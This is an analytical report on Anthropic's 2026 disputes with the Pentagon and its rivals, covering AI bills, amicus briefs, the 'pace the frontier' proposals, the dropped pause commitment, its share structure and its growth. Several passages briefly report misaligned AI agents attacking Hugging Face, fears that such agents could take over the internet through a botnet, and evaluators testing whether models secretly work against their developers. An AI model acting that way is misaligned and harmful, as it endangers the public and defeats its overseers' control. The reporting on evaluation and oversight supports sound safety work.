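*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared the three serious proposals that Congress had by December 4. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with some power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Who would test models | Control over release |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised (Trahan) | independent organisations | government could block dangerous models, but would set no binding safety standards |
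| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | independent organisations | developers would need approval before each release |
| SAFE AI Act, draft (Beyer, Jacobs, Maloy) | government evaluators inside the companies | models would have to meet government standards; commerce secretary could block them |

The MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals were days old, so the labs' earlier positions are the best guide to how they will respond. OpenAI has endorsed the audits in the original FRONTIER Act. The revised bill keeps those audits but drops the protection from stronger state laws, which may matter more to OpenAI than the audits do, since it was resisting an audit bill in Massachusetts.

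Schiff's MONITOR Act is the closest to the FAA comparison Amodei made in June, and is stricter than anything Anthropic has drafted. The SAFE AI Act would have a government agency do the evaluating, which Anthropic's framework described as ideal. It would also let the government limit how fast a developer's models improve, which the framework did not ask for, and make developers liable for unintended harm that their models do to third parties.

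The labs' positions have converged most on outside audits, but that agreement may soon matter less because the White House has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. The gap over who can stop a release narrowed partly because Anthropic backed away from its June position in its October draft. The bills will lapse when this Congress ends in early January, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the next Congress. Anthropic will then have to say whether it supports a regulator as strong as the one Amodei described.

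## How alone was Anthropic?

People who are not parties to a lawsuit can file an amicus brief to tell the judges how the case might affect them. In April 2026, 15 individuals and groups filed briefs supporting Anthropic in its D.C. Circuit case over the government's harshest treatment of the company, and one person filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, according to the docket reproduced by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

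### Who filed the briefs

The people and groups who filed briefs supporting Anthropic had little else in common. The American Civil Liberties Union filed one with the Center for Democracy and Technology, and the libertarian Cato Institute shared another with the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for digital rights. Catholic theologians filed a brief, as did 149 former judges, and a teachers' union filed with a group of investors. Several briefs came from people who had worked on national security, including former senior security officials, former civilian heads of the armed services, and Leon Panetta, a former defense secretary. Alan Rozenshtein, the law professor who found the legal case for the June export controls at least plausible, also filed in support of Anthropic.

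Employees of OpenAI and Google filed briefs "in their personal capacities" on March 13, four days after Anthropic sued, and again in April. Neither company filed under its own name, nor did any other frontier lab. This is weak evidence of what OpenAI's and Google's executives thought, because OpenAI had just won the Pentagon's business and Google was about to sign a classified agreement.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute wrote the only brief supporting the government, though two of the three judges still ruled for the Pentagon. The government has its own lawyers and needs less help. People are also more likely to file when a ruling might hurt them, and many more organisations fear sudden exclusion from federal contracts than fear that the Pentagon will have to follow its procedures. The count of briefs is good evidence of wide opposition to Anthropic's punishment, but a group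 could oppose the punishment without agreeing with the two restrictions on surveillance and weapons.

### What the trade associations were defending

Four trade associations (TechNet, SIIA, CCIA and ITI) made this distinction fairly clear in their *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026). They represent technology companies, many of which sell to the Pentagon and use Claude. The brief hardly discusses surveillance or autonomous weapons, and treats the two restrictions as ordinary commercial terms.

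For more than 30 years, Congress has told federal agencies to buy commercial products where practicable, rather than have everything made to order. Companies usually sell these products on their standard terms. The associations feared that if the Pentagon could call a supplier a security risk over terms it disliked, every contractor would have to negotiate under that threat. Some might decide to stop selling to the government.

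The associations also objected that Claude would be hard to remove. Companies use it to write code for their products, and often can't tell afterwards which code it helped write. On March 6 the Pentagon's chief information officer gave contractors 180 days to confirm in writing that they had complied with the exclusion. The associations said that contracting officers were pressing member companies to start within days or weeks, and that some members would need at least six months to replace Claude. Cloud companies that host Claude alongside dozens of other models didn't know whether they could keep offering it to customers with no connection to the government.

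TechNet and the other associations also supported Anthropic's free speech claim, partly because their members wanted the same protection. But most of their argument would have applied equally to a company in a dispute with the Pentagon over licence fees. Judge Lin cited the associations' California brief when she first ruled for Anthropic in March, according to CCIA's *Tech Industry Concerned by DC Court Ruling in Pentagon Anthropic Dispute* (2026). After Anthropic lost in Washington, CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, gave a warning that wasn't limited to disputes about AI, saying the ruling "should alarm any government contractor".

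### The petition on pacing

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an employee statement published on July 28, four days after the open-weights letter, was closer to Anthropic on substance. It warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, with AI systems doing much of the work of building their successors. Progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. The statement said that companies and countries might need more time, but that competition discouraged each of them from slowing down alone.

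The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not say when anyone should use those tools, so an employee could sign without believing that AI was already moving too fast.

Reports of the number of signatures differ because people kept signing. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* (2026) gave the total on the first day. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a GitHub user's copy of the list from that evening, shows that 267 of the 1,134 had signed anonymously. The petition's website later showed 1,171, and Fortune (2026) reported more than 1,200 on July 29. Willison counted 1,324 four days later.

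Many of the signatories were senior. Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen, who lead OpenAI's research, signed. So did Meta's chief AI scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon. Anthropic's signatories included Amodei and his co-founders Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark. Amodei was the only chief executive among the first 20 signatories listed on the website.

The lab employees did not sign the open letter on behalf of their employers, but OpenAI came close to endorsing the idea as a company. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's statement that the world may at some point need to pace AI. Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that Altman said on July 29 that he had discussed the "need" to slow down.

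In a prisoner's dilemma, everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each does better by refusing. A lab might prefer that all labs slow down, but if it slowed down alone, its customers could move to a competitor with a better model. A chief executive can therefore sincerely want a slower pace and still not slow down. This makes it hard to tell how much the labs' agreement indicated about what they would do.

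### Amodei's September essay

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on September 12, called for a slowdown. Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. He was also alarmed by the OpenAI agents that had attacked Hugging Face in July. He feared that within six to 12 months, a more capable and equally misaligned group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

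He had seen little sense in a pause in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling powerful ones. He thought researchers could learn much more from current models, so even an extra year or two would be valuable.

Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier lab gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
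2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, if they can find ways to verify compliance.

The second step may break antitrust law because competitors would be agreeing to hold back their products. ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026) reported that Amodei suggested government waivers. He committed Anthropic to the first step immediately, whatever its rivals did. That step would let outsiders check whether a lab was keeping a promise to slow down, though it would not slow development by itself.

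The replies came quickly. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised evaluators the same kind of access, according to Grech's *Dario Is Right* (2026). Elon Musk of SpaceX wrote "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was right, according to the Chinese technology site Huxiu's *从离开OpenAI，到拒绝五角大楼，Anthropic的四个侧面* (2026). Isaac's *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (2026) reported that all three agreed on the need for a slower pace.

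Grech reports that two days after the essay, President Trump called its premise a "sick conspiracy" and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. In the days that followed, neither Altman nor Musk publicly defended the position they had just taken. Trump's opposition was a serious obstacle to the second step, which needs the government's help. But Anthropic and its main rivals had for once publicly taken the same position, which the White House opposed.

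In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questioned whether the industry should police itself at all and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. A company in the lead might well want everyone to slow down. But if Anthropic's proposal were only a way to protect its lead, its trailing competitors should have been the first to object. Altman and Musk instead agreed with it, although agreeing online did not commit them to anything.

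Some of Anthropic's researchers thought it was too much like its competitors. A few days before the essay, one announced he was resigning because he believed neither Anthropic nor its rivals were acting responsibly. Another former employee, Joe Benton, wrote that many safety researchers felt their companies were trapped in a race.

### What the labs did next

Anthropic began carrying out its commitment a month later. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, was getting employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Anthropic had given the six evaluators equipment and workspace in its offices, but could require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

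OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other assessors on November 16. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes what they will do. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. A six-person team from Apollo Research will spend four months investigating whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. The assessors may see unreleased models, source code and training data, but only what OpenAI agrees each project needs.

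Mowshowitz welcomed the work but thought it fell short of Altman's promise. An assessor with access to one training run may never see something odd in a neighbouring project that an employee could follow up. OpenAI did not mention Altman's promise. It presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Anthropic had signed the accord too. The White House had evidently accepted part of Amodei's first step, even though Trump had rejected the idea behind it.

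AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by more than 100 researchers and others, had set a higher standard. It called for evaluators to have full editorial control and no other significant business with the company they examined. Anthropic's power to require redactions is hard to reconcile with full editorial control. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

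It is less clear what Google and SpaceX did after Hassabis and Musk replied. Anthropic acted first and gave broader access, and OpenAI followed a month later. But OpenAI seemed more cautious than Anthropic about going public. Huxiu reported that Altman ruled out a stock market listing in 2026 because work on safety and alignment was unfinished, while Anthropic went ahead with its own.

### Model welfare and human control

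Two newer disputes gave critics more reasons to call Anthropic an outlier. On October 8 it announced a ban, which took effect in November, on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models. Business Standard's *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (2026) explained that the ban covers only extreme cases and exempts ordinary frustration, dark fiction and research. Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, meaning that their treatment matters for their own sake.

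Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, says AI models are not conscious and do not suffer. He later called protecting their welfare "very dangerous", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026). He argued that if developers tell models during training that their welfare matters, the models will become very hard to control. That would be a serious problem even if the models did have feelings. But his argument is about training, and Anthropic could stop users from tormenting Claude without teaching Claude to value its own welfare. Suleyman speaks for only one competitor, so his criticism doesn't show that Anthropic's view is unique.

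The other dispute was about whether people should ever let superintelligent AI make decisions for society. Axios reported on November 25 that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would let it, and in many cases should. Altman and Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said humans should stay in charge, without naming Anthropic. Newsweek reported that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and that letting it drive a car was different from letting it govern. Axios stood by its report.

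Amodei's answer shows little disagreement with Wang or Altman. Some of his employees may hold a more radical view, but Anthropic says it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. That policy is better evidence of the company's position than the opinions of some of its staff.

### Where Anthropic stood alone

The table compares Anthropic mainly with the other frontier labs. Punishment means action by the government, so it does not include criticism.

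| Issue | Position | Action | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military use | OpenAI and Google stated similar limits | alone in refusing the "all lawful uses" clause | alone |
| Release of the most capable models | OpenAI also objected to the government's process | no clear difference: both complied | alone in losing models already in use |
| Open weights | more sceptical, though by how much is uncertain | the only frontier lab that did not sign the letter | none |
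| Distillation | OpenAI, Google and the government had similar complaints | not alone in making accusations | none |
| Regulation | went further than its rivals in June; OpenAI backed outside audits by September | apparently at odds with OpenAI and Google in Massachusetts | none established |
| Pacing AI development | rivals agreed in public | first of the two labs known to have embedded evaluators | none |
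| Model welfare | Microsoft's AI chief disagreed; other labs' views unclear | banned extreme cruelty to its models | none |
| AI deciding for society | little stated disagreement with OpenAI or Meta | no clear difference | none |

Military use is the only issue on which Anthropic both acted alone and was punished alone. It also had its widest support on this issue, though mostly from people and groups with no Pentagon contract to lose. The contractors spoke through their trade associations, and OpenAI and Google employees spoke as individuals. Companies that privately agreed with Anthropic had good reason to keep quiet after February, so more of them may have agreed than said so. But Anthropic's main rivals signed when the Pentagon asked them to accept the clause.

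## Do principle, commercial interest or style explain Anthropic's positions?

OpenAI and Google stated nearly the same limits on surveillance and weapons as Anthropic, but signed the Pentagon's clause anyway. Amodei attributes the difference to principle, saying that Anthropic acts on views it held before the disputes began. Critics attribute it to commercial interest, because a company that sells a closed model gains when cheap rivals face limits and when customers see it as the safe choice. Axios suggested that much of the difference was style, since Anthropic is more willing than OpenAI to fight in public.

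| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | Anthropic's positions match its earlier statements, even where they cost it money | it drops a published commitment once keeping it becomes expensive |
| Commercial interest | Anthropic backs limits on its rivals and gives way to valuable customers | it risks a large loss, or rejects a measure that would help its sales |
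| Style | Anthropic and OpenAI want similar things, but Anthropic is more combative | the two companies respond differently to the same offer |

### What Amodei had already written

Amodei, his sister Daniela and five other OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in December 2020. According to Huxiu, they left because they thought OpenAI did not take safety seriously enough. Amodei said he had taken his worries to Altman, who listened and agreed but did nothing more. He also said Anthropic had a working language model before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022, and held it back to avoid starting a race. He later admitted that the delay had badly hurt the company.

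Amodei set out his views most fully in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay he published on January 26, 2026. The next day, in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, Kahn (2026) recommended it more for its remedies than its warnings. Amodei imagines AI as capable as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asks what a government should fear from it. Among other things, he fears that someone will use it to seize power. He worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, then about democracies with advanced AI, and further down the list about AI companies.

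Dario Amodei wants democracies to use AI for defence "in all ways except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He calls domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda "bright red lines". He finds fully autonomous weapons a harder case, because democracies may need them to defend themselves. But he fears that a handful of people could run an army of drones without needing anyone else to carry out their orders.

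He opposes selling chips, chipmaking tools or data centres to China, and compares such sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. On regulation, he would start with transparency laws and add stricter rules if strong evidence of danger appeared.

The essay therefore predicts the surveillance restriction, the support for chip controls and the backing for California's SB 53. It makes no proposal about open-weight models or distillation, but Amodei argues in it that people can jailbreak any model, so developers need classifiers as a second defence against biological weapons. A developer that releases its weights cannot make users keep those classifiers, so his later doubts about open models fit the essay.

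The essay is weaker evidence than the contracts, because Amodei may have written parts of it with the Pentagon in mind. He and Emil Michael had been exchanging emails about the contract for more than seven weeks when the essay appeared. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that the Pentagon's usage policy had contained both restrictions "at all times". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, also thought the essay matched everything Amodei had said and done before.

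### The refusal that cost a contract

Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions on the Pentagon before it refused to give up the last two. It could drop the others without contradicting Amodei's rule, which allows a democracy's armed forces to do nearly anything with AI. The concessions therefore need not mean that the company was trading its principles for business.

The two restrictions do not match the essay exactly, though. Amodei put mass propaganda in the same category as mass surveillance, but Anthropic did not make it a third restriction. He also gave a different reason for the weapons restriction when negotiating with the Pentagon, saying that current models were too unreliable, a problem that better models would solve. The danger in the essay is that a few people could command an army that cannot disobey, and it gets worse as models improve. Using the milder argument with the Pentagon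 was good diplomacy but understated the disagreement.

Losing the Pentagon contract itself cost Anthropic at most about $100 million a year. That was about 1% of its run-rate revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year), which Huxiu put at $9 billion at the end of 2025. A company might give up that much for the publicity.

But Amodei was risking much more than the contract. Two days before he refused, Hegseth had threatened him with the supply-chain-risk designation, and Anthropic's lawyers later estimated that the government's measures could cost billions. Commercial interest alone explains the refusal only if Amodei expected the courts to rescue the company, or thought a reputation for integrity was worth more than the possible losses. He may have believed either, but there is no direct evidence that he did.

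A better commercial explanation is that Anthropic wants to keep its staff. Huxiu counted 44 people who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic and nine who had gone the other way. Some of Anthropic's engineers joined because of its stance on safety, and they might leave if it gave way. This gives the company a business reason to keep its principles, so an outsider can't tell from a refusal which motive was behind it.

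Style is a poor explanation for Anthropic's refusal. OpenAI considered the same clause in the same week and signed it.

### Measures that would also help Anthropic

If Amodei is right, chip controls and action against distillation would slow China's military AI. They would also protect Anthropic from companies such as Moonshot. Amodei has consistently supported chip controls, and he wrote in a footnote to the January essay that he would oppose selling chips to China even if powerful AI were much further away. But Anthropic's commercial interest in the controls has been just as constant, so his consistency is not evidence of which motive mattered more.

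Amodei's rejection of a ban on Chinese open models is more informative, because the ban would have helped Anthropic's sales. But Anthropic published his post only after many of its partners had signed the open-weights letter, and by then supporting a ban would also have hurt the company. This makes the rejection modest evidence that he acted on principle.

The January essay also includes ideas that would hurt Anthropic. Amodei suggests that governments might specifically tax AI companies, and he says ordinary corporate governance is probably not enough to control them. Congress was not close to acting on either idea, so he could support them with little risk to the company.

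The money Anthropic already spends on safeguards is better evidence. Amodei says its classifiers against biological weapons account for close to 5% of the cost of running some models. He worries that competitors will remove theirs to save money, and thinks the government may eventually have to step in. A law requiring classifiers would make the public safer, and would also remove the cost advantage of competitors that don't use them.

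### The promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stricter safeguards for models with more dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. In the original wording, quoted by PC Gamer, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

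Anthropic dropped this commitment on February 24, 2026, the day Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum. The policy covers how Anthropic develops and releases models, not what the Pentagon does with them, and Anthropic did not connect the two events in its explanation.

In the announcement, Anthropic (2026) distinguished between the steps it would take regardless of what its competitors did and those it recommended for the whole industry. It promised to publish a list of safety goals and grade its own progress, but said the goals were not "hard commitments". It also said it would publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances.

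Anthropic gave three reasons for the change: its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, Washington had turned against regulation, and no single company could implement some of the strictest safeguards alone. On the last point, it cited a RAND report which found that protecting a model against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic also mentioned "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider, reported by Firstpost, but its announcement did not list competition as a reason.

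The clearest evidence against principle as the explanation is that Anthropic gave up a published commitment when keeping it might have let rivals overtake it. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many close observers thought the company had broken its word. He found The Wall Street Journal's account, which blamed competitive pressure, too simple but not wrong.

Amodei had at least prepared readers for the change in a footnote to the January essay, where he wrote that Anthropic's own rules had repeatedly turned out "too rigid", with lines that looked silly in retrospect. The company also later added some outside scrutiny. According to its log of the policy's versions, in late April it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of the risk reports and to approve the reviewers. Earlier that month it had clarified that it was still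 free to pause whenever it thought that appropriate, but every company has that freedom, so the clarification did not replace the promise.

Anthropic's reasoning about the pause is hard to reconcile with its refusal of the Pentagon's clause two days later. If one company achieves little by holding back while others continue, then the refusal achieved little too, because xAI had already accepted the clause and OpenAI was about to. A defender could answer that the refusal kept Anthropic's own model out of uses it thought wrong, whatever other companies did, while a pause is supposed to make the world safer, which depends on whether competitors also stop. The distinction is coherent but also convenient for Anthropic, which could have lost its place among the leading labs during a long pause.

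### Can investors overrule the founders?

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, the company explains that its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Directors can therefore turn down profitable business for the sake of safety, but this duty does not require them to put safety first.

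The Long-Term Benefit Trust has the right to choose most of Anthropic's directors. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company, so a fall in profits would not cost them money. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that in early October the Trust had filled three of its four seats, the Amodeis held two, and preferred shareholders had elected one director. Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie.

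Investors still had one way around the Trust before the stock market listing. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) said that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the Trust's terms without the trustees' consent, and called this a "failsafe". Fortune (2026) described it in June as a power to terminate the Trust. The trust agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot check how large the majority had to be.

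The founders had no extra votes when Amodei refused the Pentagon. In August, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the company was planning to give them extra votes for the first time, to protect them from shareholder pressure. *Anthropic plans supervoting shares for its founders* (Dina, 2026) noted that Amodei owned only about 2% of the company.

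Anthropic's October filing set out five classes of shares for the listing:

| Class | Holder | Power |
|---|---|---|
| A | the public, the founders and others | one vote a share, but never more than 49.9% of the total |
| E | employees other than the founders | votes on a few matters only |
| F | a company owned by the seven founders | a single share with 50.1% of the general vote |
| N | mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | almost no votes |
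| T | the Long-Term Benefit Trust | elects and removes most of the directors |

*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes a warning in Anthropic's filing that public shareholders generally cannot affect any vote. Amazon and Google cannot use their class N shares to change Anthropic's policies either. This matters because Google competes with Anthropic and a warning from Amazon led to the Fable shutdown.

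Founder control is poor evidence of principle, because many technology companies have it. Lichtenberg reports that 15 of the 31 American technology companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of stock. The arrangement lets the founders put safety ahead of profit, but it also lets them do the opposite.

The Trust is a weak check on them. Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that it has no authority over strategy or daily management. Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees support them, and that the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The trustees in October were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. Amodei thanked one of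 them, Richard Fontaine of CNAS, for comments on drafts of the January essay.

The founders' power also has limits. If a majority of them cannot agree on how to use their special share, its votes follow those of the class A shareholders. The share disappears if the number of founders in the company that holds it stays below three for 90 days.

Investors can put pressure on Anthropic without voting. Mowshowitz estimated that the company had committed to roughly $800 billion of computing and would need more. It has to keep earning or raising enormous sums to pay for that, so the founders, whatever votes they hold, cannot ignore customers and investors for long. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) also suggested that the company's public benefit status could lead some investors to pay less for its shares.

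### How much was manner?

Anthropic aimed much of its public combativeness at OpenAI. At a summit in New Delhi in February, India's prime minister had the technology leaders on stage raise their joined hands, but Amodei and Altman, side by side, raised their fists instead. That month Anthropic bought Super Bowl ads mocking OpenAI's plan to put ads in ChatGPT. Altman replied by calling Anthropic authoritarian.

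Amodei was much more polite to the Pentagon. In his January 15 email to Michael, he wrote that he offered his proposals with "tremendous respect and deference" for its expertise. Michael publicly called Amodei a liar, while Amodei's rudest remarks came in a memo to his own staff. Amodei's July post on open weights was also conciliatory. Anthropic's reputation as a company that simply enjoys a fight comes mostly from its rivalry with OpenAI.

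Anthropic's style probably explains its punishment better than its positions do. Altman told his staff that OpenAI wanted the same limits as Anthropic, but he reached a deal without publicly accusing the Pentagon of anything. Michael cited Anthropic's statements to the press as a reason to distrust it, and the California court found that officials had punished the company for criticising them. A quieter company with the same two restrictions might have lost the contract without being blacklisted.

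Amodei rejects the idea that his openness was a tactical mistake. In the January essay, he says Anthropic tries to be "a policy actor and not a political one", and that many people had told him to stop disagreeing with the government in public. He answers that Anthropic's valuation had grown more than sixfold in the year it had been speaking out. This shows that speaking out had not ruined the company by January, a month before the blacklisting, but it is an odd defence of principle because it appeals to commercial success.

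### The best case for each side

A critic could argue that Anthropic keeps its principles when doing so loses it a customer, but drops them when they threaten its position in the AI race. The best example is the promise to pause, and another is the bill Anthropic drafted in October, which would have overridden state laws it had helped to pass. Mowshowitz also concluded from the share filing that Anthropic will slow down only if the whole industry does. He described its core business plan as having AI build better AI, and said the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. In July, Amodei and two co-founders had signed a petition warning about this kind of automated research.

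The critic could add that the founders have held on to their power. In January Amodei wrote that leaders of the AI boom should be willing to give away "both their wealth and their power". He and his co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. But Anthropic's October filing provided for a special share that would let each of them keep a say in the controlling vote even after giving away 98% of their shares.

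A defender would start with the two days after Hegseth's ultimatum, when Amodei could have signed, as OpenAI soon did, and kept both the contract and Anthropic's place in classified work. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, so it would not have seen the military break the limits he wanted. He refused, knowing that the government might try to drive away many of his customers. The defender could also say that Anthropic openly announced the end of its promise to pause and gave reasons, when it could have quietly ignored the promise. On the special share, the defender could say that giving the public votes would probably have pushed the company towards profit.

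Anthropic's defenders have the better case on the Pentagon, but its critics do on the pause. Amodei's change of mind fits both accounts. In January he called stopping or substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable", and in September he called for a slowdown. He had always said that stronger evidence of danger would justify stronger measures, and by September OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. But by then Anthropic was also ahead, and a slowdown would have helped it keep its lead.

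## How did Anthropic become the most valuable startup during these disputes?

Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026, the month the Pentagon blacklisted it. On May 28 Anthropic announced that it had raised another $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, including the new money. That put it ahead of OpenAI, which had reached $852 billion in March (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic leapfrogs OpenAI with a record $965 billion valuation*). By the end of its first day on the stock market in November, Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion.

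### The figures in order

| Date | Value of the company | Run-rate revenue |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | no new valuation | about $9 billion |
| February 2026 | $380 billion | $14 billion |
| Mid-April | no new valuation | over $30 billion |
| May | $965 billion | over $47 billion |
| November 19 | about $1.75 trillion | about $68 billion (four times third-quarter revenue) |

Run-rate revenue can be much higher than what a fast-growing company has earned. At the end of 2025 Anthropic's run rate was about $9 billion, but its revenue for the whole year was $4.6 billion. The company chooses when to announce a run rate, but the May figure of $47 billion, or about $3.9 billion a month, looks consistent with the accounts it later published. Mowshowitz put third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the second quarter. Second-quarter revenue was therefore about $11.6 billion, or nearly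 $3.9 billion a month.

Comparisons with other labs are less reliable. When a customer buys Claude through a cloud company such as Amazon, the cloud company keeps part of the payment. Anthropic counts the full payment as revenue, while some rivals count only what is left after the cloud company takes its share. Futurum's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* warned that this makes Anthropic look bigger next to companies that use the stricter method.

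Anthropic's revenue grew faster than its valuation. Investors valued the company at about 27 times its run-rate revenue in February and about 21 times in May. If the fight with the Pentagon had made investors more enthusiastic, that multiple might have risen. Its fall is only weak evidence that the higher valuation came from sales, because other things affect the multiple too.

In May, Anthropic was the most valuable startup that worked mainly on AI, but SpaceX was still private and worth more. AP's *Anthropic vaults to a $965 billion valuation with new funding* (2026) noted that SpaceX had reached $1.25 trillion after merging with xAI in February. SpaceX went public in June, so Anthropic could claim the title of most valuable startup by July 29, when Axios and The Next Web published their articles.

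Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had confidentially submitted draft paperwork for a listing, and it filed publicly on October 26. On November 18 it priced its shares at $83, above its earlier range of $70 to $78, according to Rogers (2026) in *Anthropic makes mega $81B IPO*. Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that the shares closed at just over $97 the next day, their first day of trading, even though the main American stock indexes fell to seven-month lows. Anthropic sold about 980 million shares for roughly $81 billion. The previous IPO record was the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

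Anthropic also reported a loss of $104 billion on revenue of $33 billion for the first nine months of 2026. About $94 billion of the loss came from an accounting rule. Anthropic had borrowed money through notes that investors could exchange for shares. As the shares became more valuable, the amount it owed noteholders also rose, and it had to record the increase as a loss although it paid out no cash. The operating loss, which leaves out such charges, was $1.26 billion. Mowshowitz calculated that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it.

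### What customers paid for

Most of Anthropic's revenue came from businesses. PitchBook (2026), which analyses companies for investors, put their share at 80% in June. Axios attributed Anthropic's lead mainly to its early focus on business customers, but warned that the lead could be brief. According to Sacra, another research company, more than 11,900 customers spent at least $100,000 each in the year to September 30 and together supplied 74% of revenue, while about 40 million smaller customers supplied the rest. Sacra also reports that the five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

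Sacra also reports net revenue retention of about 900%, which suggests that existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier, though companies calculate this measure in different ways. PitchBook had conservatively estimated 140% in June, with an upper limit of 170%. The figure matters for explaining Anthropic's success, since people who were already customers in September 2025 did not choose Claude because of what Amodei told the Pentagon the following February.

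Customers spent more mainly because Claude could do more of their work. Anthropic charges for each token a model reads or writes. Opus 4.8, the model it released in May, costs $5 for every million tokens it reads and $25 for every million it writes. A person who asks a question uses perhaps a few thousand tokens. But an agent that works through a large program for hours might read 10 million tokens and write a million, which would cost $75. If the agent saves an engineer a day's work, the engineer's company will probably run it again the next day.

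Programmers were the first large group to use Claude this way, through Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. AI Tool Briefing's *Anthropic's $965B IPO* puts Claude Code's run-rate revenue at $2.5 billion in February, about 18% of the total. It also cites spring reports that the share had risen to 50% to 60%, but such a large rise in a few months would be extraordinary, and the reports may have included other coding work done with Claude. According to the same website, large customers spend $500 to $2,000 a month per engineer, so a company with 1,000 engineers would pay $6 million to $24 million a year. Spending at this level helps explain how the number of customers paying at least $1 million a year more than doubled in about two months and passed 1,000 in April.

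Claude was also better than its main competitor at this kind of work. PitchBook reported that Opus 4.8 scored 69.2% on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 58.6%. Fortune (2026) reported that progress in cybersecurity had attracted new business customers as well. The same progress made the government fear what Claude could do to computer systems.

The supply of computing power limited how fast Anthropic could grow. It needs chips to serve customers as well as to train models, and Nolan reported that its systems had struggled at peak hours. In the spring it signed agreements with Amazon for up to five gigawatts of capacity and with Google and Broadcom for another five. It also rented chips from SpaceX, reportedly for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. Google and SpaceX sold it computing power even though they compete with Anthropic and disagree with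 it over policy. Both signed the open-weights letter in July.

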